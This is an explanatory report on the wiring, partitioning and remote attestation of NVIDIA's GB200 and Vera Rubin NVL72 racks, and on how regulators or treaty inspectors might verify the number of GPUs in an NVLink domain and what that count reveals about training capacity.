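# NVLink switch trays and fabric manager software as witnesses of rack-scale GPU domains

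## The NVL72 rack, its switch trays and remote attestation

The NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized computer for training and running large AI models. A fast internal network called NVLink connects its 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and lets one GPU directly read and write another's memory. A regulator whose rules depend on how much computing power a company has connected, or an inspector under some future AI treaty, might want proof of how many GPUs such a network joins, without having to trust the owner. The network's switches are a natural place to look for that proof, because every NVLink connection between the rack's GPUs runs through one of them.

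NVIDIA's user guide to partitioning the GB200 (2025) uses the term NVLink domain for a set of machines that can communicate over NVLink. In the NVL72, the domain is the whole rack. An administrator can divide it into partitions, which are isolated groups of GPUs, and a service called Fabric Manager sets up the routes. Whether an outsider could verify any of this depends partly on the wiring, which is easier to check, and partly on remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its own state for a distant party to check.

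### Compute trays, switch trays and the cables behind them

The rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, all removable. Each compute tray contains two modules that NVIDIA calls GB200. Each module has two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that keeps the GPUs supplied with work. The rack therefore has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Each switch tray carries two NVSwitch chips, according to *gb200 hardware architecture and component* from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor newsletter, so the rack's nine trays hold 18 in all. The trays have no GPUs. An NVSwitch chip passes data from one GPU to another. It can also do simple arithmetic along the way, such as adding numbers from many GPUs, which reduces traffic.

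Copper cables link the two sorts of tray. They are bundled in a cartridge in the backplane behind the trays. Sliding a tray into its slot plugs it into this existing wiring, and the slot determines which links the tray gets. The cartridge also contains a small memory chip with the chassis serial number, which the management software reads to tell one chassis from another. The serial number would stay the same even if every tray in the rack were replaced.

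### The wiring sum

A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink links, as NVIDIA lists on its NVLink product page. Each of the 18 switch chips has 72 ports. The two sides of the rack then match exactly:

- 72 GPUs × 18 links = 1,296 links
- 18 switch chips × 72 ports = 1,296 ports

The count of 72 NVLink ports per switch chip is well supported. NVIDIA's technical post on the GB200 lists 144 ports per switch tray, each running at 100 gigabytes per second. That is 72 ports for each of the tray's two chips, and 1,296 across the rack's nine trays. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's total speed at 28.8 terabits per second, which also implies 72 ports. The 100 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so each port carries 50 gigabytes, or 400 gigabits, per second each way, and 72 times 400 gigabits is 28.8 terabits.

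Matching totals do not show which GPUs connect to which switch chips. The totals would also match if each switch chip took all 18 links from just four GPUs, which would split the rack into 18 separate groups of four. The speed between pairs of GPUs rules this out. NVIDIA's product page gives the GPU-to-GPU bandwidth through the switches as 1,800 gigabytes per second, which is the full speed of all 18 links together.

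Suppose GPU A has *a* links to a switch chip and GPU B has *b* links to the same chip. The smaller of *a* and *b* limits the speed of traffic from A to B through that chip. A's traffic cannot detour through a second chip, because no ports are left over for links between switches. For A to reach B with all 18 links at full speed, *b* must therefore be at least as large as *a* at every chip, and since both GPUs have 18 links in total, *a* and *b* must be equal at every chip. The same holds for every pair, so all 72 GPUs have the same number of links to any given chip. Since the chip has 72 ports, each GPU has one link to it.

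Every switch chip therefore has exactly one link to every GPU in the rack. Any two GPUs are connected by 18 separate routes, each passing through one of the 18 switch chips. Removing a whole switch tray would eliminate two of these routes, leaving the GPUs in one domain with a ninth less bandwidth. Because each chip is connected to all 72 GPUs, the state of one chip's ports would in principle be enough to count them, and the other 17 chips could each be used to cross-check the count.

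NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, part of its documentation for administrators, gives example counters that fit this picture fairly well. They cover seven racks with 63 switch trays and 126 switch chips, which is the expected nine trays and 18 chips per rack. Seven full racks would have 504 GPUs, but the counters show 492 because three of the 126 compute trays are absent from the count. The software also flags 54 switch chips, three racks' worth, as missing an NVLink. NVIDIA doesn't explain the 54, but the wiring predicts it if the three absent trays belong to three different racks, since every switch chip in a rack loses four links when one compute tray is missing. A working rack may therefore have fewer GPUs than the 72 in the product's name, which is the number in a full rack.

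The full NVL72 has no free switch ports, so an operator cannot enlarge its domain just by cabling it to a neighboring rack. A larger or more spread-out domain needs a different arrangement of switches. NVIDIA's two-rack version, the NVL36x2, has 36 GPUs and nine switch trays in each rack. According to SemiAnalysis, half of each switch chip's bandwidth goes to the backplane and half to the front of the tray. That leaves 36 ports per chip for the GPUs in the same rack. Each rack's 18 chips therefore provide 648 ports for GPUs, which again matches the number of GPU links, since each of the 36 GPUs has 18. The other half of the bandwidth serves what NVIDIA calls trunk links, which connect switches to each other, while access links connect switches to GPUs.

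So a domain of 72 GPUs may have nine switch trays or 18. An inspector who counted trays without knowing the cabling could misjudge the number of GPUs in a domain by a factor of two. Designs could vary more than this, since NVIDIA puts the limit for this generation of NVLink at 576 GPUs in one domain.

### Bandwidth inside the rack and between racks

Engineers quote a link's speed either in one direction or as the sum of both. NVIDIA's NVLink figures use the sum, so a Blackwell GPU's 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) is 0.9 TB/s out and 0.9 TB/s in. The figure for a whole rack is 72 times the per-GPU figure, with some rounding.

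The Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 NVL72, is now in full production. It also joins 72 GPUs, but uses sixth-generation NVLink, with twice as many links per GPU and twice as many switch chips. According to Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, its 36 switch chips put every GPU one hop from every other. The 72 GPUs have 36 links each, which makes 2,592 links in total, or 72 per switch chip. The Vera Rubin bandwidths below are NVIDIA's current figures.

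| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink links per GPU | 18 | 36 |
| Switch chips per rack | 18 | 36 |
| Links between GPUs and switches | 1,296 | 2,592 |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack, both directions | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Many documents, including NVIDIA's NVLink product page, give higher figures for Vera Rubin of 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, which NVIDIA lowered in October 2026. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a Brazilian news report, NVIDIA explained that the older figures were preliminary development targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The date of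 the specification therefore matters for any rule or test based on NVLink bandwidth.

NVLink stops at the edge of the domain. To build a cluster of thousands of GPUs, an operator connects many racks through a second network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, the standard technologies for linking servers. Engineers call the network inside the domain scale-up and the network between domains scale-out. The scale-out network has its own adapters. For the GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell rack, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists four per compute tray, one for each GPU.

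Each GPU in the Vera Rubin NVL72 has 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth, counting both directions, a ratio of about 6.7 to 1. At peak rates, a GPU could send the full contents of its 288 GB of memory to another GPU in the same rack in about 0.2 seconds, at 1.5 TB/s one way, and to a GPU in another rack in about 1.3 seconds.

The ratio of NVLink bandwidth to scale-out bandwidth is easy to get wrong. Aubrey gives a Rubin GPU's scale-out bandwidth as 1.6 terabits per second, which is 0.2 TB/s and counts only one direction. Comparing that with NVLink's two-way figure would wrongly give 15 to 1. The correct ratio was 9 to 1 until the October revision, when NVIDIA lowered the NVLink figure and raised the network figure from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s.

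NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would form about 382 domains if the builders use NVL72 racks throughout. Proof that each domain joins 72 GPUs would not show how many domains the site has or how the scale-out network connects them.

### Remote attestation, with one device

Suppose an inspector in another country wants to know what software is running on a network adapter in one of these racks, such as the ConnectX-9 in the Vera Rubin rack, which Aubrey lists as having device attestation among its functions. The operator controls the building, the servers and the internet connection. If the adapter simply sent its software version, the operator could intercept the message and send a different one. The steps below are the general method of attestation, though makers differ in the details.

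The remedy begins at the factory, where the maker builds a secret number, the private key, into a part of the chip that the adapter's ordinary software cannot read. The maker also builds in a small program that nobody can alter afterwards and that runs first when the power comes on. The key and the program together form the root of trust. Nothing underneath the root of trust checks it, so the inspector has to trust that the maker designed and manufactured it properly.

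When the adapter starts, the root of trust measures the firmware, the software that runs the device, before letting it run. Measuring the firmware means computing its hash with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character in the firmware produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The root of trust puts the hash in a register, a small store that later software can add to but cannot overwrite.

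Firmware usually loads in stages, and each stage measures the next. If $R$ is the content of the register, $P$ the next program and $H$ the hash function, the update is

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(P))$$

where the two bars mean that one number follows the other in a single string. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious program that loads at the third stage can push further values into the register, but by then the second stage has already recorded the intruder's hash, and the intruder has no way to take it out again.

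The inspector, acting as verifier, now sends the adapter a nonce, a random number the inspector has never used before. The adapter combines the nonce with the register's content and signs the result with its private key. This signed message is the evidence, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it was signed with that private key and hasn't been changed since.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record a good answer, install different firmware, and keep sending the old answer. Aubrey mentions that operators can update the software of Vera Rubin's switch trays while they are in service and swap the trays without shutting down the rack, so evidence about a tray can go out of date in minutes.

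So far the inspector knows only that some private key signed a fresh message, and the operator could have generated that key on a laptop. To rule this out, the maker issues a certificate for each device, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine adapter. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and so on up to the maker's root key. The inspector needs to obtain the root's public key only once, by some reliable route, to check the certificate chain of any adapter the maker has produced.

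To interpret the register, the inspector compares its 256-bit number with a reference value, the number that a known version of the firmware should produce. The maker may publish a list of these values. A more suspicious inspector could ask for the source code, have experts read it, compile it and compute the hash independently. If the signature is valid but the number matches no reference value, the inspector has learned only that a genuine adapter is running unfamiliar firmware.

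If every check succeeds, the inspector can conclude that a genuine adapter holding a particular key signed this message after the nonce was sent, and that the adapter had loaded a known version of the firmware when it last started. The evidence does not show what the adapter is connected to. An adapter in a full NVL72 rack and an identical one on a workbench with nothing attached will give the same measurement with valid signatures, because the hash covers the firmware and not the cables. The evidence also does not establish the adapter's location, since an operator who receives the nonce at one site can forward it to a genuine adapter at another and send back the answer. And if an attacker breaks into the firmware through a bug after it has loaded, the register keeps the value it had before the break-in.

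A hash of a switch's firmware does not contain the number of GPUs in the NVLink domain, just as it does not contain the cabling. To include that number in the evidence, a program has to read the state of the links and add the count to the message before the device signs it. If that program is part of the measured firmware, the inspector can find out how it counts the GPUs and decide whether to believe the result. If the operator's software supplies the number and the root of trust signs whatever it receives, the operator can report 8 GPUs when there are 72, and the signature will still be valid.

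## What the size of an NVLink domain means

Before anyone writes a program that counts the GPUs in a domain, they need to decide what it should count. For one NVL72 rack on a single afternoon, the truthful answer might be 72, 68, 36 or 24. At least five numbers could pass for the size of the domain:

1. The design maximum is the most GPUs that a given model's slots, cables and switch ports can join. For the NVL72 it is 72, even if half the slots are empty.
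2. The installed count is the number of GPUs in trays that sit in the domain's slots, whether or not they work.
3. The healthy count is the number of GPUs that Fabric Manager has discovered over NVLink and whose links all work.
4. The partition size is the number of GPUs that an administrator has assigned to one partition.
5. The job size is the number of GPUs in the domain that one program is using at a given moment.

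The healthy count is the least stable of these. A GPU drops out of it for a few seconds when someone resets it, and all the GPUs in a tray drop out when the tray reboots. According to NVIDIA's partition guide for the GB200, if one switch tray fails, every GPU in the rack loses its NVLink connection and the software marks them all as disconnected. The healthy count then falls to zero, even though all 72 GPUs are still installed, 16 switch chips still work, and the remaining wiring would still connect every GPU.

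### How partitions work

Under NVIDIA's rules, a GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and a partition cannot span two domains. A domain of 72 GPUs can therefore have at most 72 partitions that contain GPUs. But partitions may also be empty, and the GB200 software has identifiers for 32,766 partitions, so the number of partitions does not indicate the number of GPUs.

By default, a domain starts with one partition, which each GPU joins when Fabric Manager discovers it. If this default partition is disabled, GPUs cannot communicate with each other over NVLink until an administrator creates a partition.

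The administrator can list a partition's members by GPU identifier or by location, but cannot mix the two in one partition. The identifier is a 64-bit number that each GPU receives during manufacture, and the location specifies the chassis, the slot, the host computer within the slot and the GPU within the host. A location-based partition can include locations that may still be empty. When someone inserts a tray in one of them, Fabric Manager adds the tray's GPUs to the partition and sets up their routes. A partition with no members has no type until it gets its first one.

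The control plane, which consists of Fabric Manager and two related services, associates each GPU with a partition key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. One of those services, the NVLink subnet manager, originated in NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches. In InfiniBand, a partition key is a group number, not a cryptographic secret.

Changing a partition doesn't require moving any cables, and NVIDIA says setting one up takes a few seconds. Reorganizing a whole rack takes longer. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example in which an administrator splits a 72-GPU rack in half by deleting the default partition, creating two empty ones, adding the GPUs one at a time and then resetting them. Until the reset, the GPUs can report the wrong partition number. NVIDIA advises operators to schedule a maintenance window because the change disrupts running work. Still, one person could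 merge two 36-GPU partitions into one of 72 remotely.

Many operators may not use partitions to separate customers. NVIDIA notes that the job scheduler and IMEX, a service that manages memory sharing between machines, together often provide enough isolation. A rack run this way could have nine jobs of eight GPUs each in a single partition of 72 GPUs.

### One rack, five counts

A full NVL72 has four GPUs in each of its 18 compute trays. Suppose the administrator uses GPU identifiers to create partitions of 36, 32 and 4 GPUs, which occupy nine trays, eight trays and one tray. A customer is running a single job on all 32 GPUs of the second partition when one of that partition's trays fails.

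The job fails along with the tray. Fabric Manager marks the tray's four GPUs as having no NVLink, but they stay in the partition until the administrator removes them. The partition still has 32 members, of which 28 work. The customer restarts the job on 24 of these and keeps four in reserve. The administrator then moves the failed tray's GPUs into an empty partition set aside for repairs, which is the main use NVIDIA gives for empty partitions. After that, a technician slides the tray out of the rack.

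| | Before the failure | Tray fails, job restarts | GPUs moved to repair partition | Tray out of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design maximum | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Installed count | 72 | 72 | 72 | 68 |
| Healthy count | 72 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Partition sizes | 36, 32, 4 | 36, 32, 4 | 36, 28, 4 and 4 in repair | 36, 28, 4 and 4 in repair |
| Job size | 32 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the last column, the partition sizes still add up to 72, although the rack contains only 68 GPUs. The software keeps the missing four on the repair partition's list, tagged with their old locations. An inspector who added up the partition sizes would count four GPUs that could be under repair elsewhere or in another country.

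The software also gives each partition a health rating, but the rating doesn't change when a partition loses a compute tray, so the second partition would still appear as healthy with four of its 32 GPUs dead.

### Moved trays, joined racks and shared memory

Suppose a technician moves a compute tray to the one empty compute slot in its rack, which leaves the number of installed GPUs unchanged. If the tray's partition is defined by GPU identifier and the new slot belongs to no partition, the GPUs stay on its list and the software updates their location. If the partition is defined by location, it loses the GPUs because it still covers the old slot. The old locations stay on its list with the GPU identifiers set to zero, so its listed size can be four higher than the number of GPUs in it.

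The domain size does change if the tray moves to a different rack, falling by four GPUs in one domain and rising by four in the other. An inspector who visited the two racks on different days could count the same four GPUs twice unless they recorded the identifiers.

The two-rack NVL36x2 is harder to classify by eye because its two chassis have separate serial numbers, but trunk links join them. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* treats the pair as one domain, like a single NVL72 rack. The design maximum is therefore 72 GPUs, and a partition can lie within one rack or span both.

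NVIDIA lists two versions of the NVL36x2. One has nine compute trays per rack with four GPUs each, and the other has 18 per rack with two GPUs each. Anyone who counted the trays in the second version and assumed four GPUs in each would get 144 GPUs instead of 72.

Each switch tray in the NVL36x2 has 18 sockets for trunk cables, which run to the tray in the same position in the other rack. A full set would be 162 cables, if each cable fills one socket at each end. Unplugging all of them would leave two domains of 36 GPUs. The effect of unplugging a few depends on a software setting, which could differ between data centers. If there are no spare trunk links, the default keeps every GPU connected at a lower speed, while another setting disconnects some GPUs so that the rest can run at full speed.

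NVIDIA also uses the word "partition" in a second sense. Its Infra Controller, which manages whole data centers, lets customers create logical partitions. When a rack has no more room, the controller creates another NVLink partition in a second rack and adds it to the same logical partition. GPUs in the two racks cannot share memory. A customer with 80 GPUs in one logical partition would have at least two NVLink partitions in two domains, so the rule against NVLink partitions that span domains still holds.

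A case where GPUs in different partitions can share memory is more awkward. On the GB200, two GPUs connect to each Grace CPU without going through the NVLink switches. With a feature called extended GPU memory, these GPUs can use memory attached to the CPU as well as their own. According to NVIDIA's *Extended GPU Memory*, GPUs can also reach such memory on other processors through the switches.

NVIDIA warns that the direct route bypasses the address translation that normally keeps one virtual machine out of another's memory. If the two GPUs are in different partitions, both can still access the shared memory, so the isolation fails. NVIDIA recommends enabling the feature only where partitions consist of whole compute trays, as they do in the worked example. In the same guide's FAQ, NVIDIA says that partitions cannot share a CPU. That is hard to reconcile with the warning, or with the statement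 that a 72-GPU domain can have 72 partitions of one GPU each.

For a cloud customer, this is a possible leak to one neighboring GPU. It would matter more to a regulator if one owner controlled both partitions. If the owner put one GPU from each of the rack's 36 pairs in partition A and the other in partition B, each partition would have only 36 members. But a GPU in A could write data to the CPU memory it shares with its neighbor in B, the neighbor could read the data, and NVLink could then carry it to any other GPU in B. All 72 GPUs could exchange data through the 36 pairs this way, though presumably more slowly than over NVLink alone. NVIDIA does not describe such a setup, and it would probably need custom software, but an inspector who saw only the partition sizes could not detect it.

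### Product names and larger domains

The number in a product's name may not match any of the five counts. A GPU package, the unit that goes on a circuit board, can contain several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. Blackwell and Rubin packages each have two large compute dies. The 72 in GB200 NVL72 is the number of packages, but in 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would count dies from the Rubin generation on. As Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on data-center hardware, pointed out, the planned Vera Rubin NVL144 would still have had 72 packages.

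NVIDIA later went back to counting packages and launched the system as Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It also updated the name in an earlier blog post and added a note about the new branding. The same post still lists 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs for Kyber, a planned larger rack. That figure came from 144 packages with four dies each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). In that post, NVIDIA therefore counts packages for Vera Rubin but dies for Rubin Ultra.

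The name NVL576 has since come to refer to a different machine. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported it as a single rack due in the second half of 2027. At NVIDIA's 2026 GTC conference, it was a system of several racks, as was the later NVL1152. SemiAnalysis (2026) noted that these two systems would be the first to use optical connections in the scale-up network. Converge Digest describes a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's reference design for large installations, that has 576 Rubin GPUs but no domain larger than 72, because each of its eight NVL72 racks has a separate NVLink network.

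| System | What the number counts | GPU packages | NVLink domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | Dies | 72 | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (current name) | Packages | 72 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2025 plan, one rack) | Dies | 144 | 1 |
| Kyber NVL144 (2026 plan, one rack) | Packages | 144 | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2026 plan, eight racks) | Packages | 576 | 1 |
| DGX SuperPOD of eight Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | Packages, per rack | 576 | 8 |

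Software can also make the GPU count wrong. On DGX B200 and B300 servers, NVIDIA's MLOPart feature makes each GPU appear to programs as two devices, so a program that counted devices would report twice the real number of GPUs.

It is unclear when the larger domains will arrive. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber NVL144 had slipped from 2027 to 2028 because the circuit board that carries its NVLink connections was hard to manufacture. It also reported that NVIDIA had canceled NVL72x2, a stopgap made of two racks back to back, after large customers objected. The eight-rack NVL576 would probably be late too, or ship in small numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

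NVIDIA denied that Kyber was delayed and told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact, but didn't say whether any dates on it had changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). About a week later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 will have 72 packages, no more than today's racks.

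Packages also vary in computing power. Shortly before the Kyber report, NVIDIA cut the Rubin Ultra package from four dies to two, which halved its computing power.

### The count a rule would have to name

A rule limiting how many GPUs an owner can join over NVLink would have to apply to the installed count. The owner can change the partition size in software and the job size by restarting a program, and one bad switch tray can reduce the healthy count to zero. If the rule limited any of these three instead, the owner could comply during an inspection and exceed the limit soon afterward with the same hardware.

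The design maximum is harder to manipulate, and an inspector can work it out from the wiring. It may also be close to the actual number of GPUs, since the software counted only about 2 percent fewer in NVIDIA's example of seven racks. But a limit based on the design maximum would treat a rack with two compute trays the same as a full one, which seems unfair to an owner who has no more trays. If the limit used the installed count instead, an owner with empty slots and spare trays could quickly raise that count after an inspection. A sensible compromise would be to limit the installed count but treat empty slots as full unless an inspector has sealed them.

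The rule would also have to specify that it counts GPU packages, and that a domain includes everything the NVLink cabling connects, regardless of the number of racks or how the owner has partitioned it. A limit on what a single cloud customer may use would more naturally be based on partition size instead, provided that all of one customer's partitions in a domain count together, and that partitions sharing a Grace CPU count as one when extended GPU memory is on.

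## What domain size would tell a regulator

A limit on the size of an NVLink domain is useful only if the size indicates what the owner can do with the GPUs. A regulator might hope to learn from domain size how many chips an owner has, whether they could train a very large AI model, and whether they could run one. Domain size helps with counting chips when used alongside other records, but it is little help with the other two questions unless the regulator also knows how fast the domain can exchange data with systems outside it.

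### Proposals to limit or verify connections

In its 2023 chip export rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for ways to exempt some powerful chips from control. It wanted designs that would stop a buyer from combining many of them to train a large model. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI accelerators that communicate quickly with each other but whose traffic with anything outside is limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might sign its messages to the others with a private key in a tamperproof root of trust, so that the others could detect a device from outside the group.

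Limiting one direction could be enough, because groups of chips that train a model together normally have to send their own results and receive the other groups' results. The limit is severe. A Vera Rubin NVL72 would fit easily within 256 accelerators, but its 72 GPUs can together send more than 14,000 GB/s through the scale-out network.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, addressed the bureau's question in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) by proposing the "fixed set." *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes it as a pod of preauthorized chips with fast links inside the pod and restricted bandwidth outside it. Ansari considers such limits speculative if they must be built into the chip, but achievable in the near term if other data center equipment imposes them.

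*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on verification at least as much as restriction. One problem it covers is selective reporting, where a developer reports the work of some chips in a cluster and leaves out the rest. This would be harder if an auditor could verify which chips were connected.

For high-risk cases, O'Gara and colleagues also discuss two kinds of limit. In a fixed set, the chips test for unauthorized changes and stop working if they find any. With an adjustable cap, chips check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only a regulator or another trusted party can change how many may connect. The fixed set is awkward to repair because GPUs in large clusters fail regularly and the replacements would need authorization. The researchers leave the right pod size and bandwidth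 open.

Either management software or switches could do the checking, but both have drawbacks. Management software has detailed information about a cluster, but a dishonest operator might tamper with it. Switches only have information about the devices directly connected to them. This limitation matters less inside an NVL72, where every switch chip connects to all 72 GPUs, but it still applies to a cluster of many racks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) lists proving which chips form a cluster as an unsolved problem. The arguments below assume that a regulator could somehow get a true count.

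*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting the limit in the networking equipment, so that it works with existing chips. An operator would wire the chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and only 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) between pods. Inspectors and security cameras would check the equipment without access to the operator's code or data. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years. The operator could easily undo the limit by changing the equipment, so it depends on inspectors continuing to have access.

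*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty that covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The H100 is an older NVIDIA GPU that serves as a common unit of computing power. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if an operator has networked them to work together. A rack split into smaller NVLink domains would still count as one cluster, because its GPUs would still be in the same place.

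| Proposal | Purpose | Size of the group | Outside bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, example | Exempt some chips from export controls | Up to 256 accelerators | At most 1 GB/s in one direction |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Complete reporting, and limits in high-risk cases | Left open | Left open |
| Scher and Thiergart, example | Show that a site is not training a large model | 128 H100s | At most 1 Mb/s each way |
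| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Bring clusters under the treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Over 25 Gbit/s is one test of a cluster |

### Counting chips

The case for counting chips assumes that computing power is a fair measure of what an AI developer can do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defends this assumption by arguing that frontier AI needs computing power and is likely to rely on it more as its abilities widen. One objection is that better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, accept this and conclude that a treaty's threshold would have to fall over time. But a lower threshold would also cover smaller sites, which are harder to find.

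By one estimate, satellites can identify most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and uses the same kind of cooling units as many ordinary commercial buildings. The draft treaty puts 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 989 trillion each. NVIDIA rates a GB200 NVL72 at about 180,000 trillion, so one rack equals about 182 H100s. A single hidden rack could easily escape notice, and it would take 55 racks to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents.

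The sizes of an owner's declared domains add up to the owner's total only if the owner has declared every domain, and the count for one rack provides no evidence about a rack in another building. Sales records can fill some of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. If a regulator knew from such records that an owner had bought 7,200 GPUs, and the declared domains added up to 6,480, the regulator could ask about the other 720.

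The regulator would also need to know the GPU model, since 72 older GPUs have much less computing power than 72 new ones. Seven of the GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 would exceed the draft treaty's limit on computing power, and two of its compute trays hold more than seven. Five Rubin GPUs would exceed the treaty's separate limit on memory.

Domain size is probably most useful for checking other reports. Suppose a developer declares a training run on 48 GPUs in a domain that the regulator knows has 72. The developer then has to account for the other 24, which may have been idle or used by someone else. Without the domain count, the regulator might not know that those 24 GPUs exist.

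### How long one domain would take to train a large model

A limit on domain size would not necessarily limit training. The most capable models have come from very large training runs, which need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. NVLink is the fastest connection those chips have, but in an ordinary data center, chips in different domains can also exchange data quickly enough to train together.

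A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. If a training run takes $C$ operations, and $N$ racks each have a peak speed of $P$ operations per second and achieve a fraction $u$ of it, the run lasts

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times P \times u}$$

For a GB200 NVL72, $P$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$, or 180 petaFLOP/s, in BF16. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training. NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Training rarely meets that condition, so the lower figure, called dense, is the right one here.

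A realistic value for $u$ is 40 percent. Scher and Thiergart use data from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each group of 128 H100s processed 131,072 tokens (short pieces of text) every 6.2 seconds. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each group did about $5.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, or 41 percent of its peak.

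At 40 percent utilization, one rack would take 44 years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations, and 1,000 racks would take 16 days. The table gives the times for several thresholds in laws and proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list most of these thresholds.

| Operations | What happens at this threshold | One rack | 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | Draft treaty begins monitoring | 1.6 days | 2 minutes |
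| $10^{24}$ | Draft treaty prohibits the run | 161 days | 4 hours |
| $10^{25}$ | EU AI Act presumes systemic risk | 4.4 years | 1.6 days |
| $10^{26}$ | US developers had to report the run, under an order since revoked | 44 years | 16 days |
| $10^{27}$ | Two other proposals prohibit the run | 440 years | 161 days |

The largest domain in both columns is 72 GPUs. A regulator who knew only that number could not tell a machine that needs 44 years from one that needs 16 days. Training in an 8-bit format could roughly halve all these times but would not change the ratio between the columns.

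The 1,000-rack column assumes that racks work together as efficiently as the GPUs within one rack. Llama 3.1 405B is good evidence that they can come close. Meta trained it on about 16,000 H100s at the 41 percent rate calculated above. NVLink joined only the eight GPUs in each server, and the scale-out network connected the servers. A domain limit of eight GPUs would therefore not have prevented one of the largest training runs of 2024.

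Still, a single domain matters if the threshold is low enough. In a little over five months, one GB200 NVL72 could complete a run that the draft treaty prohibits. Some proposals also set thresholds for speed. One by Miotti and colleagues would require a license from $10^{17}$ operations per second, which is less than one rack's peak. Another by Aguirre starts at $10^{18}$, or six racks. The number of racks matters far more at the higher thresholds. A site of 55 racks, near the limit of what satellites can reliably identify, would need about ten months to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

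### Training across slow links

A regulator could respond by also limiting the connections between domains, as the fixed set would. Scher and Thiergart work through an example of how slow those connections would have to be.

The most common way to divide up a large training run is data parallelism, in which each pod has its own copy of the model and processes different text. Each pod computes a small correction to every parameter, then the pods average their corrections and continue from the result. For a model of 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a full set of corrections is about 810 GB. A pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction to exchange one set every 6.2 seconds.

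Running a finished model needs far less bandwidth than training. A token takes at most 17 bits, so a pod of 128 H100s that reads 40,000 tokens per second needs about 85 kilobytes per second. Training needs 1.5 million times as much. A limit anywhere between the two rates would interfere with training and leave ordinary use of a text model almost unaffected.

Low-communication training narrows this gap. In one method, DiLoCo, each pod trains on its own for many steps before it shares anything. Scher and Thiergart cite a test by Douillard and colleagues in which a model of 150 million parameters did about as well with one exchange every 500 steps as with ordinary training. Jaghouar and colleagues repeated this with 1.1 billion parameters and found a small loss of quality with an exchange every 125 steps. Other methods compress the corrections. Wang and colleagues shrank them by a factor of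 117 without harming the result, although they were fine-tuning an existing model rather than training a new one.

Scher and Thiergart assume that each method reduces the bandwidth needed for training by a factor of 100, or 10,000 together. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). They set their limit about a hundred times lower, to make even this kind of training very slow.

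| Use or limit | Bandwidth per pod |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s |
| Draft treaty's test for a cluster, 25 Gbit/s | 3.1 GB/s |
| Bureau's example limit | 1 GB/s |
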